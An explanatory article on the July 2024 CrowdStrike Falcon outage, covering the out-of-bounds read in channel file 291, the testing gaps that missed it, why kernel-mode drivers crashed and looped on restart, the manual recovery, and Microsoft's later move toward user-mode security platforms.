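# The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage: how deep integration amplified one software defect

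## What happened on 19 July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its security software, Falcon. About 8.5 million Microsoft Windows computers crashed. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals delayed procedures and some emergency telephone lines went down. Doan and Day (2024), writing only a day later in *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, ranked the outage above every earlier computer failure. The defect was small. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update made Falcon look for a 21st item in a list that held 20.

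### Release and withdrawal

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC on Friday, 19 July. That was just after midnight in New York, early morning in Europe and working hours in much of Asia and Australia. Some accounts, including Microsoft's, give the date as 18 July because it was still Thursday evening on the US west coast, where Microsoft has its headquarters.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update as part of regular operations, to gather data on possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) adds that the update was meant to help Falcon detect a new misuse of named pipes, a normal Windows feature through which programs pass data to one another. The misuse came from some of the ready-made software tools that attackers often use to control machines on a network they have broken into.

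CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty version at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. The *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the web page where CrowdStrike collected its advice to customers, also gives the figure of 78 minutes.

A computer was at risk only if it ran Windows, had version 7.11 or later of the Falcon program, which CrowdStrike had made generally available on 28 February, and received the update during the 78 minutes. Mac and Linux machines were unaffected because they do not use the file that was updated. Windows machines that first connected after 05:27 were also unaffected. A laptop in Chicago that was shut down on Thursday evening and opened on Friday morning would have worked normally, while a server or an airport display that ran through the night was exposed. In the Americas, at least, the timing must have spared many desktop computers but affected machines that organisations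 never switch off.

CrowdStrike described the machines that downloaded the file as "susceptible" to a crash, which does not necessarily mean that all of them crashed. Somewhat more machines may therefore have received the update than crashed.

The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file. It did much less for those that had already crashed, many of which technicians had to repair by hand. CrowdStrike tracked the recovery by counting the Windows machines with Falcon that were in contact with its servers and comparing that number with the count before the update. It reported that the count was above 97 percent of its earlier level by the afternoon of 24 July, Pacific time, and about 99 percent by 29 July. These percentages cover all Windows machines with Falcon, including those that never crashed, so a one percent gap could represent a much larger share of the machines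 that did. But CrowdStrike normally sees the count vary by about one percent from week to week, so the gap remaining on 29 July may have been ordinary fluctuation.

### An accident

The outage was not a cyberattack, as George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's founder and chief executive, said in a statement to customers that day. The US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) repeated this in its alert, *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), but attributed the finding to CrowdStrike, so the alert is not independent confirmation.

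Microsoft published better evidence a week later in *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024). Its engineers examined crash reports that Windows machines had sent in, traced the crashes to a memory error in a CrowdStrike component, and confirmed CrowdStrike's own account of the fault. CrowdStrike also had outside reviewers look at the defect, and reported that an attacker could not have exploited it.

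Criminals took advantage of the confusion. On the first day, CISA saw phishing attempts, which are messages meant to trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. CrowdStrike then warned of a malicious archive file that appeared to target its customers in Latin America.

### The 8.5 million machines

The number that almost every account of the outage repeats comes from Microsoft. In Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, a post of Saturday 20 July, the company estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. (Taken together, the two figures imply a world total of more than 850 million.)

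The 8.5 million figure is an estimate, and the post does not explain how Microsoft calculated it. The crash reports that Microsoft analysed the following week cannot be used to check the figure, because they cover only some of the machines that went down. Microsoft samples such reports and receives them only from customers who agree to send them. The security news site Dark Reading at first reported that Microsoft had revised the figure, but issued a correction on 30 July in *Microsoft Talks Kernel Drivers Post CrowdStrike Outage* (2024), saying that Microsoft had not.

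The estimate also counts only machines, not the passengers stranded by crashed check-in systems or the patients whose appointments hospitals moved. Microsoft attributed the wide effects of a failure on so small a share of the world's computers to "the use of CrowdStrike by enterprises that run many critical services". Falcon's customers are mostly organisations rather than households, and when an airline's computers stop, this affects people who have never heard of CrowdStrike. CISA's *JCDC’s Industry-Government Collaboration Speeds Mitigation of CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) lists air travel, healthcare and financial operations among the essential services that suffered. More than 1,000 representatives of US federal agencies joined online briefings as part of CISA's response.

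### What Falcon is and where it runs

Falcon is endpoint security software, which runs on each computer in an organisation's network to detect and block attacks. These computers, called endpoints, include laptops, servers and check-in kiosks. CrowdStrike calls the part of Falcon that it installs on the customer's computer the sensor.

How much harm a fault in such a program can do depends on which of Windows' two modes it runs in. Ordinary applications, such as a browser or a word processor, run in user mode. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that Windows gives each of them a private area of memory, so one application cannot alter another's data. If the word processor crashes, the user can reopen it, and the browser keeps running.

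Kernel mode is the most privileged level at which code runs in Windows. The core of Windows runs there, along with many drivers, which are pieces of software that extend the operating system. Applications are kept separate in memory, so one can usually crash without affecting the rest. Everything in kernel mode shares a single area of memory, and a driver that crashes there takes down the whole operating system. Part of Falcon's sensor is a kernel-mode driver, and the error of 19 July occurred in that driver.

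CrowdStrike can change a sensor already installed on a customer's machine in two ways. It can release a new version of the sensor with new code, or it can send a content update, which gives the existing sensor new detection data without changing its code. CrowdStrike calls this data Rapid Response Content and delivers it in channel files, which CrowdStrike (2024) likens to instruction manuals for the sensor. The company updates channel files several times a day, and the one behind the outage was number 291.

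Rapid Response Content is configuration data, not program code or a driver, as CrowdStrike has stressed. But a kernel-mode driver had to read that data, and data the driver could not handle was enough to halt the machine.

The faulty update did not involve artificial intelligence. Falcon does use AI models to detect attacks, but CrowdStrike ships these with new versions of the sensor. The update was Rapid Response Content, which CrowdStrike describes as separate from the models. Because no AI system failed that day, any lesson for AI has to come from comparing two ways of relying on software.

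### Depth, reach and advice

That comparison needs two measures which everyday talk about "dependence" on technology tends to run together.

Integration depth is how directly a component's failure stops or changes the system around it, with no person or separate program able to intervene first. When reporters asked Ann Johnson, a security executive at Microsoft, how another company's update could bring down Windows, she compared it to filling a car with bad fuel, Doan and Day report. The fuel passes through the whole engine, and nobody inspects it between the tank and the cylinders. A car's radio is much less deeply integrated, because the driver can still get home if it fails completely. Falcon's driver was deeply integrated into each computer. How deeply each computer was integrated into the work of an airport or a hospital is a separate question, and depends on such things as whether the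 staff could carry on with pen and paper.

Reach is the number of people or machines that use a component, whatever they depend on it for. A national weather forecast has enormous reach because millions of people hear it, but very little depth, because a wrong forecast does little harm to people who can also look out of the window. Falcon's reach was modest for popular software. It ran on more than 8.5 million machines, since that figure leaves out Macs, Linux machines and Windows computers that were off at the time, but on far fewer than Windows itself.

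The AI systems that most people know combine the two measures very differently. An AI model, here, is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text or other output, and people usually put questions to one through a chatbot. An advisory model is an AI model whose output has no effect until a person reads it and decides to act. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil dried kidney beans, which are poisonous when undercooked, and it gives a time that is far too short. The cook may check the packet or remember how a parent did it, or may believe the answer and serve the beans. The term "advisory" describes how people use a model, not how capable it is. The same model is no longer advisory once somebody lets it run commands or change files by itself.

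Both explanations of the outage's scale so far have come from Microsoft. The company's post emphasized who the customers were, while Johnson's comparison emphasized where in the machine the software ran. If the choice of customers accounts for most of the damage, any supplier on which hospitals and airlines all rely might cause something similar, perhaps even one whose product only gives advice. If the software's place in the machine accounts for most of it, a product that only gives advice looks like a different kind of risk. The speed of delivery may also have mattered. CrowdStrike released and withdrew the file within 78 minutes, and in that time it took down millions of machines. It is not obvious how much of the harm a slower release would have prevented.

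Why did a defect on fewer than one in a hundred Windows machines do so much damage? If a flaw entered an AI model that hundreds of millions of people use, but only for advice, would the harm spread in the same way?

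## The coding error and why testing missed it

The 20 items on the list were details about a named pipe. When a program on a Windows computer creates a pipe, Falcon's driver gathers these details and compares them with the rules in channel file 291. One rule in the update of 19 July referred to a 21st detail, which the driver had not gathered. Most of what is known about how this happened comes from CrowdStrike's own root cause analysis, published on 6 August 2024. Microsoft's crash reports confirm some of it but contain nothing about the testing.

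### How a detection rule reaches the driver

To detect a new kind of attack, CrowdStrike first builds a template type, which is code with a fixed set of fields to fill in later, into the sensor. The template type at fault, introduced in sensor version 7.11, covered named pipes and other ways Windows programs exchange data, known as interprocess communication (IPC). A separate Template Type Definitions file records how many inputs each template type uses and what kind of data each input holds.

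CrowdStrike's detection engineers then fill in the form in a cloud system that takes its layout from the definitions file. Each completed form is a template instance, which serves as a rule with one criterion for each field. The criteria are regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, so a criterion might match every pipe name that begins with certain letters. If a field's contents do not matter, the engineers enter a wildcard, which matches anything.

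In the same system, a program called the Content Validator checks the finished rules against the definitions file. CrowdStrike puts the rules that pass this check in a channel file, which the sensors download. On the customer's computer, a part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter reads the file and compares each criterion with the corresponding input. Depending on the customer's settings, the sensor may then record the activity or block it.

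For the IPC template type, the definitions file listed 21 inputs, but the sensor code that collected the inputs and passed them to the interpreter supplied only 20. The engineers and the validator both relied on the definitions file, so they worked from the incorrect count of 21. The root cause analysis does not explain why the numbers differed.

### A list of 20 and a rule about item 21

A program usually stores a list as a row of equal slots in memory and calculates each item's location from its position in the list. If each slot takes up 8 bytes, item 1 is at the start of the list, item 2 is 8 bytes further on, and item 21 would be 160 bytes from the start. If the list has only 20 items, that location is just past its end, where the program may be storing something different. The sensor's code is in C++, which lets a program read that location anyway unless the programmer has added a bounds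 check to compare the requested position with the length of the list. The Content Interpreter had no such check for these inputs.

For example, two rules can both be correct for a form with 21 fields, but only one of them causes harm. The first requires item 3 to begin with "abc" and has a wildcard for item 21. The interpreter checks item 3 and never reads item 21, because any value would match. The second rule also requires item 3 to begin with "abc", but it requires item 21 to begin with "xyz". To test that, the interpreter reads whatever lies beyond the end of the list.

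The slots in Falcon's list contained pointers, numbers that give the location of the details elsewhere in memory. When the interpreter read past the end of the list, it picked up a number and treated it as a location, and trying to read from there caused the crash. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to cope with faulty content, but Windows does not allow a driver to recover from this kind of memory error, so the whole machine stopped.

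### Why every check passed

CrowdStrike could first have caught the mismatch when it built the sensor, but the software that compiled the template types into it did not check whether the code supplied as many inputs as the definition specified.

CrowdStrike also tested the template type during development, both manually and automatically. The automated tests ran a fixed set of 12 cases, which the company had chosen to represent normal use, on every supported version of Windows. They checked that the right data reached the template type and produced the right alerts. Someone chose the criteria for these tests by hand and put a wildcard in the 21st field of every rule, so repeating the tests would never have made the interpreter try to read the missing input.

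On 5 March 2024 CrowdStrike ran a stress test on machines with a variety of operating systems and workloads. Stress tests measure how much of a computer's capacity a new template type uses, whether it slows the machine down and how many detections it produces. The company runs them with a rule that matches any possible value, which is a sensible way to load the system because the rule matches as often as possible. But the interpreter does not need to fetch an input to apply a criterion that matches everything, so the test was poorly suited to finding a missing input.

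The template type passed, and CrowdStrike released the first real rule the same day. It released three more between 8 and 24 April. All four had a wildcard in field 21 and worked as expected on customers' machines.

The two rules of 19 July went through the Content Validator, and one of them contained a specific criterion for field 21. The validator passed that rule because the definitions file listed 21 inputs. CrowdStrike calls this a logic error in the validator. The validator compared the rule with the file correctly, but the file listed more inputs than the sensor supplied. To catch the fault, it would have had to check the rule against the sensor's actual number of inputs.

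CrowdStrike did not run the new rules through an interpreter on a test machine before releasing them. It normally tested a template type together with its first rule and relied on the validator for later ones. The preliminary review attributes the company's trust in the July update to the testing before the first release in March, confidence in the validator, and the success of the earlier rules. None of these involved an interpreter fetching the 21st input.

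The earlier successes were probably the most persuasive, but they were good evidence only that rules with a wildcard in field 21, the unused field, were safe. Over more than four months, the interpreter must have applied such IPC rules a vast number of times on a great many computers. It had never applied one with anything else in that field, and waiting longer would not have changed that. A thirteenth test case, with any specific criterion in field 21, would very probably have crashed the test machine at once.

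Outside certification had the same gap. CrowdStrike submits each new version of the Windows sensor to Microsoft's hardware certification programme, which tests it extensively, but only with the channel files that exist at the time. Certifying version 7.11 before its release therefore could not have covered a rule that engineers wrote in July.

Google made a similar mistake a year later. On 29 May 2025 it added new code to a system that checks requests to its cloud services. According to Google's incident report, which Simon Willison (2025) excerpted on his blog, the company released the code one region at a time without trouble, because the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change. That change came on 12 June. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the new policy data contained blank fields, which made Google's software crash repeatedly.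 Google had released its code more cautiously than CrowdStrike released its July rules, but the gradual release still didn't test the faulty part.

### What the crash reports show

When Windows halts, it can save a crash dump, a record of what was in memory and in the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the values the processor is working on. Microsoft published extracts from one such dump on 27 July, and CrowdStrike later published its own with notes.

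The two dumps came from different computers but show the same failure at the same instruction in CrowdStrike's driver. CrowdStrike's notes identify the register that held the position of the requested item. Its value was 20, which refers to the 21st item because positions are counted from zero. The same register contains 20 in Microsoft's dump, although Microsoft did not comment on it. This supports CrowdStrike's account, because Microsoft had published the number ten days before the root cause analysis appeared.

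The crash reports Microsoft receives are compressed, so its engineers could not see much of the code that ran before the failure. They found channel file 291 in the crash data but did not try to trace how its contents led to the invalid read. CrowdStrike is the only source for that link and for the whole history of the tests.

The dumps do settle an early argument about whether a null pointer was to blame. A post on X made that claim on the day of the outage and drew more than 25,000 reposts, and The Stack, a technology news site, reported that several engineers had also blamed a null pointer. A null pointer holds the address zero to mark that it leads nowhere, and forgetting to check for one is a very common error. Tavis Ormandy (2024), a vulnerability researcher at Google, pointed out that the address in the crash was not zero but 9c, which is 156 written in hexadecimal, the notation programmers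 use for memory addresses. He still thought the explanation plausible, because a program that looks 156 bytes into an object whose address is zero will arrive at address 156.

The driver did check for null. In both dumps, the instructions just before the failure test whether the address is zero. That test catches only a zero address, and this one was not zero, so the program tried to use it. The address in CrowdStrike's dump was ffffd6030000006a, a large number with no valid memory behind it.

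The dump suggests where this false address came from. The first of the 20 pointers leads to the location directly after the end of the list, where the driver kept the length of the first piece of text, followed by the text's address. A program looking for a 21st pointer would have read that length instead. The false address ends in 6a, which is 106 in decimal, a believable length for a piece of text. The digits before it were probably left over from earlier use of the memory. The false address in Microsoft's dump ends in 74, or 116, which fits the same pattern. If this reading is right, it may also explain the 9c in the viral post, because a length of 156 (9c) with only zeros before it would look very much like a null pointer with a small offset.

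Another early theory blamed null bytes, or zeros, in the channel file, but these were a result of the crash. Vumetric's *How did a CrowdStrike file crash millions of Windows computers* (2024) mentions this speculation and CrowdStrike's denial. People who examined crashed machines had found channel files containing only zeros, and CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* of the null bytes explains why. When a program creates a file, Windows immediately fills the space on the disk with zeros so that nobody can read what another program once stored there. To save time, it writes the new data to the disk a little later and meanwhile keeps it in memory, where other programs can already use it. On the affected machines, the sensor had received and read a proper channel file, but the computer crashed before Windows had copied the data to the disk.

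### The repairs to the code

CrowdStrike wrote the first repair on the day of the outage. It added a check to the software that builds the sensor, which blocks any template type whose definition and code have different numbers of inputs. The check went into regular use on 27 July. CrowdStrike also used it to examine all its other template types, on every operating system, and found no other mismatch.

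On 25 July, CrowdStrike added the missing bounds check to the Content Interpreter, along with a test that the list is as long as the rules require. It also corrected the sensor code to supply all 21 inputs. Both repairs required new program code on customers' machines, which CrowdStrike planned to make generally available by 9 August for every affected version of the sensor. The bounds check is the more general repair because it covers any later rule with the same fault. If it had been in place on 19 July, the new rule would presumably have failed to work, leaving a gap in CrowdStrike's detection instead of crashing millions of computers.

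CrowdStrike changed the validator to allow only wildcards in field 21, which was a quicker way to protect older sensors. A fuller check, due by 19 August, would reject any rule with criteria for more inputs than the sensor supplies.

CrowdStrike changed its tests as well. Automated tests now try a specific criterion in every field of every template type. CrowdStrike also tests each new rule before release, even when earlier rules of the same type have worked. Its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the new test procedures as complete on 6 August. For channel file 291, the company added fuzz testing, which feeds in large numbers of random or malformed inputs to see what breaks. It also promised to release new rules in stages.

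### Would proof or a safer language have prevented it?

Some critics thought these repairs did not address the underlying problem. In *Crowdstrike's outage should not have happened*, Eduardo Bellani argued that CrowdStrike was only fixing individual flaws, and that software this critical should be formally verified, which means proving facts about a program before anyone runs it. He had in mind tools such as SPARK, a programming language designed so that software can carry out these proofs. A proof covers every possible input, including those that no tester thought to try.

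*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025), which uses the outage as one of its examples, describes the fault as a loop through 21 entries in a list of 20. The crash dump shows a single lookup instead. The difference matters for testing because a loop through all 21 entries would have read past the end of the list on its first run, in development, while an error in a single lookup could stay hidden until a rule needed the 21st entry.

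Formal verification catches this kind of error well. To prove that the interpreter never reads outside its list, a tool would have had to show that the requested position is always below 20. It could not have done so, because the position came from a file that CrowdStrike could change at any time. The proof would have failed until the programmers added a bounds check.

A proof depends on the description of what the program should do. CrowdStrike could have proved that the Content Validator correctly enforced the definitions file, and the validator would still have passed the faulty rule. Proofs are also expensive. A 2024 article on SPARK, quoted by Bellani, recommends the highest level of proof only for the most critical applications. Proving that a program stays within the bounds of its lists is much less ambitious, and would have been enough to catch this error.

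In Dartmouth's *CrowdStrike Outage* (2024), computer scientist Sergey Bratus argued that programmers should stop writing checks on complex data by hand. Instead, they should describe the data once, in a precise form that a computer can read, and generate the checks from that description. Microsoft does this for parts of its Azure cloud service, in a project called EverParse. The root cause analysis came out after Bratus made his proposal. CrowdStrike, it turned out, already had such a description, the definitions file, and a validator that followed it, but the sensor code didn't match them. A better validator alone would not have prevented the mismatch. Bratus's method would have prevented it if CrowdStrike had also used the description to generate the code that supplied the inputs.

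Bratus also objected to the idea that data is safer than code and so needs less testing, and seems to have been right about the testing. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) of 7 August, a reply to claims that attackers could exploit the fault, gives the best argument for the other side. The interpreter can only match text in a fixed sequence of steps, and a channel file cannot give it new instructions or make it do general calculations. These limits are a real safeguard against attack, but they did not help with reliability, because even such limited data could determine which part of memory a driver tried to read.

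The most popular remedy was a memory-safe language, such as Rust, which prevents a program from reading memory that it should not. Built In's *The Shift To Memory-Safe Code Is Coming for Your Industry*, by an author whose company is moving to such languages, claims that one could have avoided the outage. It would certainly have prevented the invalid read. But Rust could not have rejected the faulty rule in advance, since the requested position arrived in a data file long after the programmers had finished the code. As MathWorks' *Understanding memory safety* explains, Rust detects a read beyond the end of a list while the program is running and, by default, stops the program in what programmers call a panic. (MathWorks sells tools that look for such errors in advance, so it has an interest in pointing this out.)

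For an ordinary application, stopping is much better than continuing with false data, but in a driver it may be no improvement, because a panic there can also bring down the machine. The programmer Julio Merino made this argument in *CrowdStrike and Rust* (jmmv.dev, 2024), a few days after the outage. He accepted that Rust would have prevented this bug, but he listed other mistakes inside the kernel that can make a computer unusable, such as two tasks that wait for each other forever. Rust does offer a way to fetch an item that forces the programmer to handle the case where it doesn't exist. A driver written that way could have skipped the bad rule and carried on. A C++ driver with a bounds check could have done the same, though the check is easier to forget in C++.

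Rust programmers can also leave the possibility unhandled by using a command called "unwrap", which causes a panic if something is wrong. Merino gave a careless unwrap as an example of what might crash a kernel. On 18 November 2025, an unwrap helped to take down much of the network of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects many websites (Cloudflare, 2025). A database change had doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's software used to recognise automated traffic. The new file was larger than the software allowed, and the error message that Willison quotes from Cloudflare's report shows that the program panicked at an unwrap. The code was in a memory-safe language and ran outside the kernel, but visitors to Cloudflare's customers' websites still got error pages.

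## Why the error stopped whole machines and had to be repaired by hand

Ordinary programs often try to read memory they aren't allowed to access, and usually the worst result is that the program closes. On 19 July the same mistake crashed whole computers, many of which crashed again every time they restarted. The difference came from where Falcon's driver ran and how early it loaded, which also explains why customers needed days to recover even though CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file in 78 minutes.

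### One bad read, two outcomes

Windows keeps tables that match each memory address a program uses to a physical location, and the processor consults them whenever the program reads data. If an address has no valid entry, the processor interrupts the program and passes control to Windows, an event called a page fault. Most page faults are harmless because they only mean that a program needs data that Windows moved to the disk when memory was short.

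If Falcon's interpreter had run in user mode, an invalid address would still have caused a page fault. Windows would have found no data for that address and returned an error to the program. A program can include code to handle such an error. If it doesn't, Windows closes the program and reclaims its memory. Other programs keep running, and Windows can restart the failed one a moment later.

The sequence begins the same way in kernel mode. Microsoft's published crash dump lists, in order, the functions that led to the halt. CrowdStrike's driver read from an address with no valid entry, the processor raised a page fault, and Windows' memory manager found nothing to fetch. The next function is KeBugCheckEx, which stops Windows and shows the blue error screen.

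Windows stops deliberately at this point. Because all kernel code shares the same memory, a driver that uses an invalid address may already have damaged data belonging to the file system or another driver. If Windows kept running, it might write the damaged data to the disk. The faulty driver had probably damaged nothing, since it had only read from the wrong place, but Windows cannot reliably detect whether data has been damaged.

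Windows could not have closed only the part that failed, either. In Microsoft's crash dump, the failing task belonged to Windows' own System process, so there was no application to close. A driver that stops halfway through its work can also leave other parts of the system waiting for it indefinitely. Microsoft writes that kernel code on every operating system needs extensive testing because it "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application".

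Tony Anscombe of ESET, a security company that competes with CrowdStrike, told Geller (2026) that the outage would probably have been much less severe if the Falcon process had run in user mode. CrowdStrike has been more cautious, pointing out that some faults in user-mode security services can also crash a machine. Windows does halt when certain essential user-mode programs fail, but an ordinary program that reads beyond the end of a list does not normally crash the whole machine.

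### Why restarting did not help

Restarting a computer clears its memory, which fixes many faults. This fault came back because the sensor stores its channel files on the disk, so the driver read the same faulty file after every restart.

Windows loaded CrowdStrike's main driver, the one that failed, very early in each restart. Each Windows driver has a start setting, and Microsoft published the settings for CrowdStrike's. A small driver called CSBoot has the value 0 and belongs to a group that Windows loads first, before other drivers that might be malicious. The main driver has the value 1, so Windows loads it while the kernel is still setting itself up, well before anyone can sign in. Windows' own services create named pipes as the machine starts, so the main driver soon had to apply the new rule, and the computer halted again.

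Under the published settings, Windows should also continue without a driver that fails to load. This safeguard did not help because CrowdStrike's driver loaded correctly and failed only afterwards.

Some machines stayed up briefly between restarting and crashing. If the sensor downloaded the corrected file in that time, the crashes stopped, because the sensor uses the newest version even when the faulty one is still in the folder. CrowdStrike therefore advised customers to try restarting first, with the machine connected to the network by cable, because a cable gives it internet access considerably faster than Wi-Fi. Restarting could not fix a machine that always crashed before it reached the network.

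### Why security companies use the kernel

Security companies know that a fault in the kernel can halt a machine, and they had reasons for working there anyway.

From the kernel, a security product can observe the whole system. Windows notifies drivers when a program starts or when one changes a file, and Falcon's main driver is of a type that is also notified when a program creates a named pipe. These notices let the driver act before the program does. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in Windows design, told Geller that a kernel driver can examine a newly started program and end it before it does anything. Software in user mode has traditionally received the notice only afterwards, when a short-lived malicious program may already have finished.

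Security software loads early because bootkits and rootkits, malicious programs that install themselves deep in the system, often start before ordinary software. A security product that loads after them has to rely on information from a system that an attacker may already have altered. Loading early was therefore part of the protection customers paid for, but it also turned one crash into a loop.

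A driver is also harder to switch off. An attacker with administrator rights can close most ordinary programs, and security software is an obvious target. According to CrowdStrike, Falcon's driver lets the sensor keep working even if an attacker interferes with its user-mode part.

This resistance has limits. Help Net Security's *Elastic Defend now covers 800+ vulnerable drivers* (2026) describes how ransomware groups install a genuine driver that Windows trusts but that has a known flaw, then use the flaw to reach the kernel and disable the security software. The security company Elastic has detection rules for more than 800 such drivers. Attackers used one of them, an anti-rootkit driver from the antivirus company Avast, to shut down protected programs. A security company's driver may help to defend the kernel, but it can also give attackers access to it.

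Speed is the other technical reason. Passing every event to a user-mode program and waiting for an answer takes time, which adds up on a busy network or disk. CrowdStrike also gives an example in which the problem is more than delay. Ransomware can encrypt files in a way that makes its writes visible only as paging, the traffic by which Windows moves the contents of memory to and from the disk. A user-mode program that had to approve this traffic might itself be partly on the disk at the time. Windows would then have to load the missing part into memory, which is also paging, before the program could decide whether to allow paging.

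CrowdStrike also kept code in the kernel to stay compatible with older versions of Windows. In 2024 it still supported customers with Windows 7, released in 2009, and for simplicity it supplied one kernel-level sensor for all versions. Code that newer versions could have run in user mode therefore had to stay in the kernel.

Microsoft accepts most of these reasons, and its own security products also use kernel drivers, but it says the benefits come "at the cost of resilience". It recommends keeping only a small sensor in the kernel to collect data and enforce decisions, and doing the rest in user mode, including handling updates and parsing content. Parsing means reading data and interpreting it, which is close to what Falcon's Content Interpreter was doing when it failed. Microsoft had earlier made a similar change to Windows by moving the code that reads font files out of the kernel.

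In 2017 CrowdStrike also moved some of its work out of the kernel, putting a machine learning engine for detecting malicious files in a restricted user-mode process. There are strong reasons to have a driver in the kernel, but much weaker ones to have that driver interpret files that the company changes several times a day. The best reason is speed, because the driver has to compare a great many events with the rules in those files. Even then, a user-mode program could test each new file first and pass it to the driver only if nothing went wrong.

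### Repairing the machines

If a machine kept crashing after a restart on a wired network, somebody had to remove the faulty file. Falcon's main driver does not run in Windows' safe mode, which loads only the most necessary drivers, or in its recovery environment, a small separate system for repairs. A technician started the machine in one of these, opened the CrowdStrike folder among the Windows drivers, deleted every file whose name began with C-00000291 and restarted normally. The driver then had no faulty rule to apply, so the computer stayed up and could download the corrected version.

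The repair was not difficult, and on a single machine it might take a few minutes. But the tools companies use to manage computers remotely generally need Windows to be running. An organisation with 10,000 crashed machines in shops and branch offices therefore could not send one command to all of them, and needed a person at the keyboard of most of them.

Encryption slowed the repairs. Many organisations use BitLocker, a Windows feature that encrypts the disk so that a thief cannot read it. BitLocker normally unlocks the disk automatically during start-up, but the recovery environment may require a recovery key. Each machine has its own 48-digit key, which the person making the repair had to find and type in.

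Companies usually keep these keys in a central system. CrowdStrike's hub linked to instructions for seven such systems and to a guide on recovery without a key. If the central system ran on a Windows server with Falcon, staff might have to repair that server before they could unlock anything else.

Virtual servers, which exist only as software in a data centre, have no physical keyboard, so their administrators had to repair them through the virtual disk. They could detach the disk from the crashed server, back it up, attach it to a healthy server, delete the file and move the disk back. Restoring a copy of the disk from before 04:09 UTC was simpler but lost any data the server had saved since.

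CrowdStrike gradually made the repair easier. It published a tool for making USB sticks that could start and repair a crashed machine, and a video showing employees working from home the steps. On 22 July it introduced automated repair techniques. By the next day, it had also added the faulty file to Falcon's list of known bad files for most customers, which could end the crash loop on machines with a strong network connection. Customers on its two government systems had to request this change. Someone still had to plug in each USB stick, however, and the list change could not reach machines that never got online.

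CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but recovery took much longer. On 24 July, almost six days after the withdrawal, CrowdStrike's count of connected Windows machines was above 97 percent of its earlier level. On 29 July, almost eleven days after the withdrawal, it was about 99 percent.

The earlier figure is more informative, because a gap of one percent is normal from week to week. If the gap on 24 July was close to 3 percent, at least 250,000 machines were missing, and normal variation would explain only about a third of them. The 97 percent includes machines that never crashed, so it is not the share of affected machines that had recovered. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike says most Falcon sensors now up and running* took it to mean that the vast majority of affected sensors had recovered, which may well have been true.

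A count of machines also gives a spare laptop the same weight as a server on which a whole company depends. Delta Air Lines, for example, took longer to recover than its competitors.

### Moving security software out of the kernel

Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 to discuss how to prevent a repeat, and launched the Windows Resiliency Initiative two months later. Microsoft (2024) promised a way to recover machines remotely, new Windows features that would let companies build security products outside kernel mode, and an agreement with those companies to release updates gradually.

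The new features became the Windows endpoint security platform. Microsoft announced in *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) that a private preview for selected security companies would begin in July 2025. Progress was slow. In March 2026, Geller reported that about a dozen companies were working closely with Microsoft under non-disclosure agreements. They had to go through decades of code and list every function they needed to keep. Anscombe expected the work to continue for a long time, and no release date was public.

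Microsoft released the platform for general use on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026 (also reported in Noureen's *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT*, 2026). According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), a security product can now run in user mode while Windows watches for relevant activity and notifies the product, which can then block the activity. The first version covers areas such as files, processes and the registry (the database where Windows keeps its settings).

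Some code therefore stays in the kernel, but it is Microsoft's. Elastic Security Labs' *Windows Endpoint Security Platform* examines this code, which is in a file called wesp.sys. Fewer companies will need to put their own code in the kernel for these tasks, which removes many possible sources of a crash. But a fault in the shared code could affect several companies' products at once.

The release did not change Falcon immediately. Microsoft listed eight products that would use the platform, with Falcon due in the first quarter of 2027. Microsoft's Defender was due in the same quarter, but only as a preview. Products from Bitdefender and Sophos were due first, before the end of 2026.

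CrowdStrike does not plan to give up its driver either. Its chief technology innovation officer, Alex Ionescu, described the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that customers already have. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* notes that Microsoft has not imposed a general ban on kernel drivers. The companies' plans so far match Anscombe's prediction of a mixture of kernel and user-mode software.

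### What the companies fear losing

Their hesitation has a lot to do with the advantages that brought them into the kernel. Yosifovich told Geller that leaving the kernel completely was "almost impossible" without major redesign or weaker products. His concern that products would learn of activity too late applies to the older user-mode methods. Microsoft responds that the platform can block activity. Windows intercepts it in the kernel, so a user-mode product no longer has to find out afterwards. This works only for the activities that the platform covers.

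Tampering is harder to rule out. Jeff Tang, an independent consultant, said that a security program in user mode has the same power as the malicious software it is trying to stop, so either could disable the other. This was truer of older versions of Windows. Microsoft points to protected processes, which even an administrator cannot normally close, and to enclaves, areas of memory that Windows isolates from the rest of the system. CrowdStrike already uses protected processes but still wants a driver to back them up.

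Attacks using Avast's driver shut down protected processes from inside the kernel. They are not a clear argument for keeping security software there, because an attacker with that much power can interfere with a security company's driver too. They are at least as good an argument for keeping flawed drivers out of the kernel, and Windows now blocks a list of known flawed drivers by default.

Anscombe also worried that user-mode products could slow computers down, and that customers might then turn features off and be less secure. Microsoft said in 2024 that it was working with security companies to match the kernel's performance, and ESET said in 2025 that it was giving Microsoft detailed feedback to prevent any loss. In March 2026, though, Anscombe said that testing was still "further down the line". IlSoftware.it concluded after the November release that the companies still had to show that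 their new products could offer comparable protection and speed.

The same article raises the possibility that security companies will lose some independence, because more of their detection will pass through a central part of Windows. Microsoft's Defender competes with their products, so they would rely on a rival for information that their own drivers now collect. But Microsoft plans to use the platform for Defender too, so it has a reason to make the platform work well.

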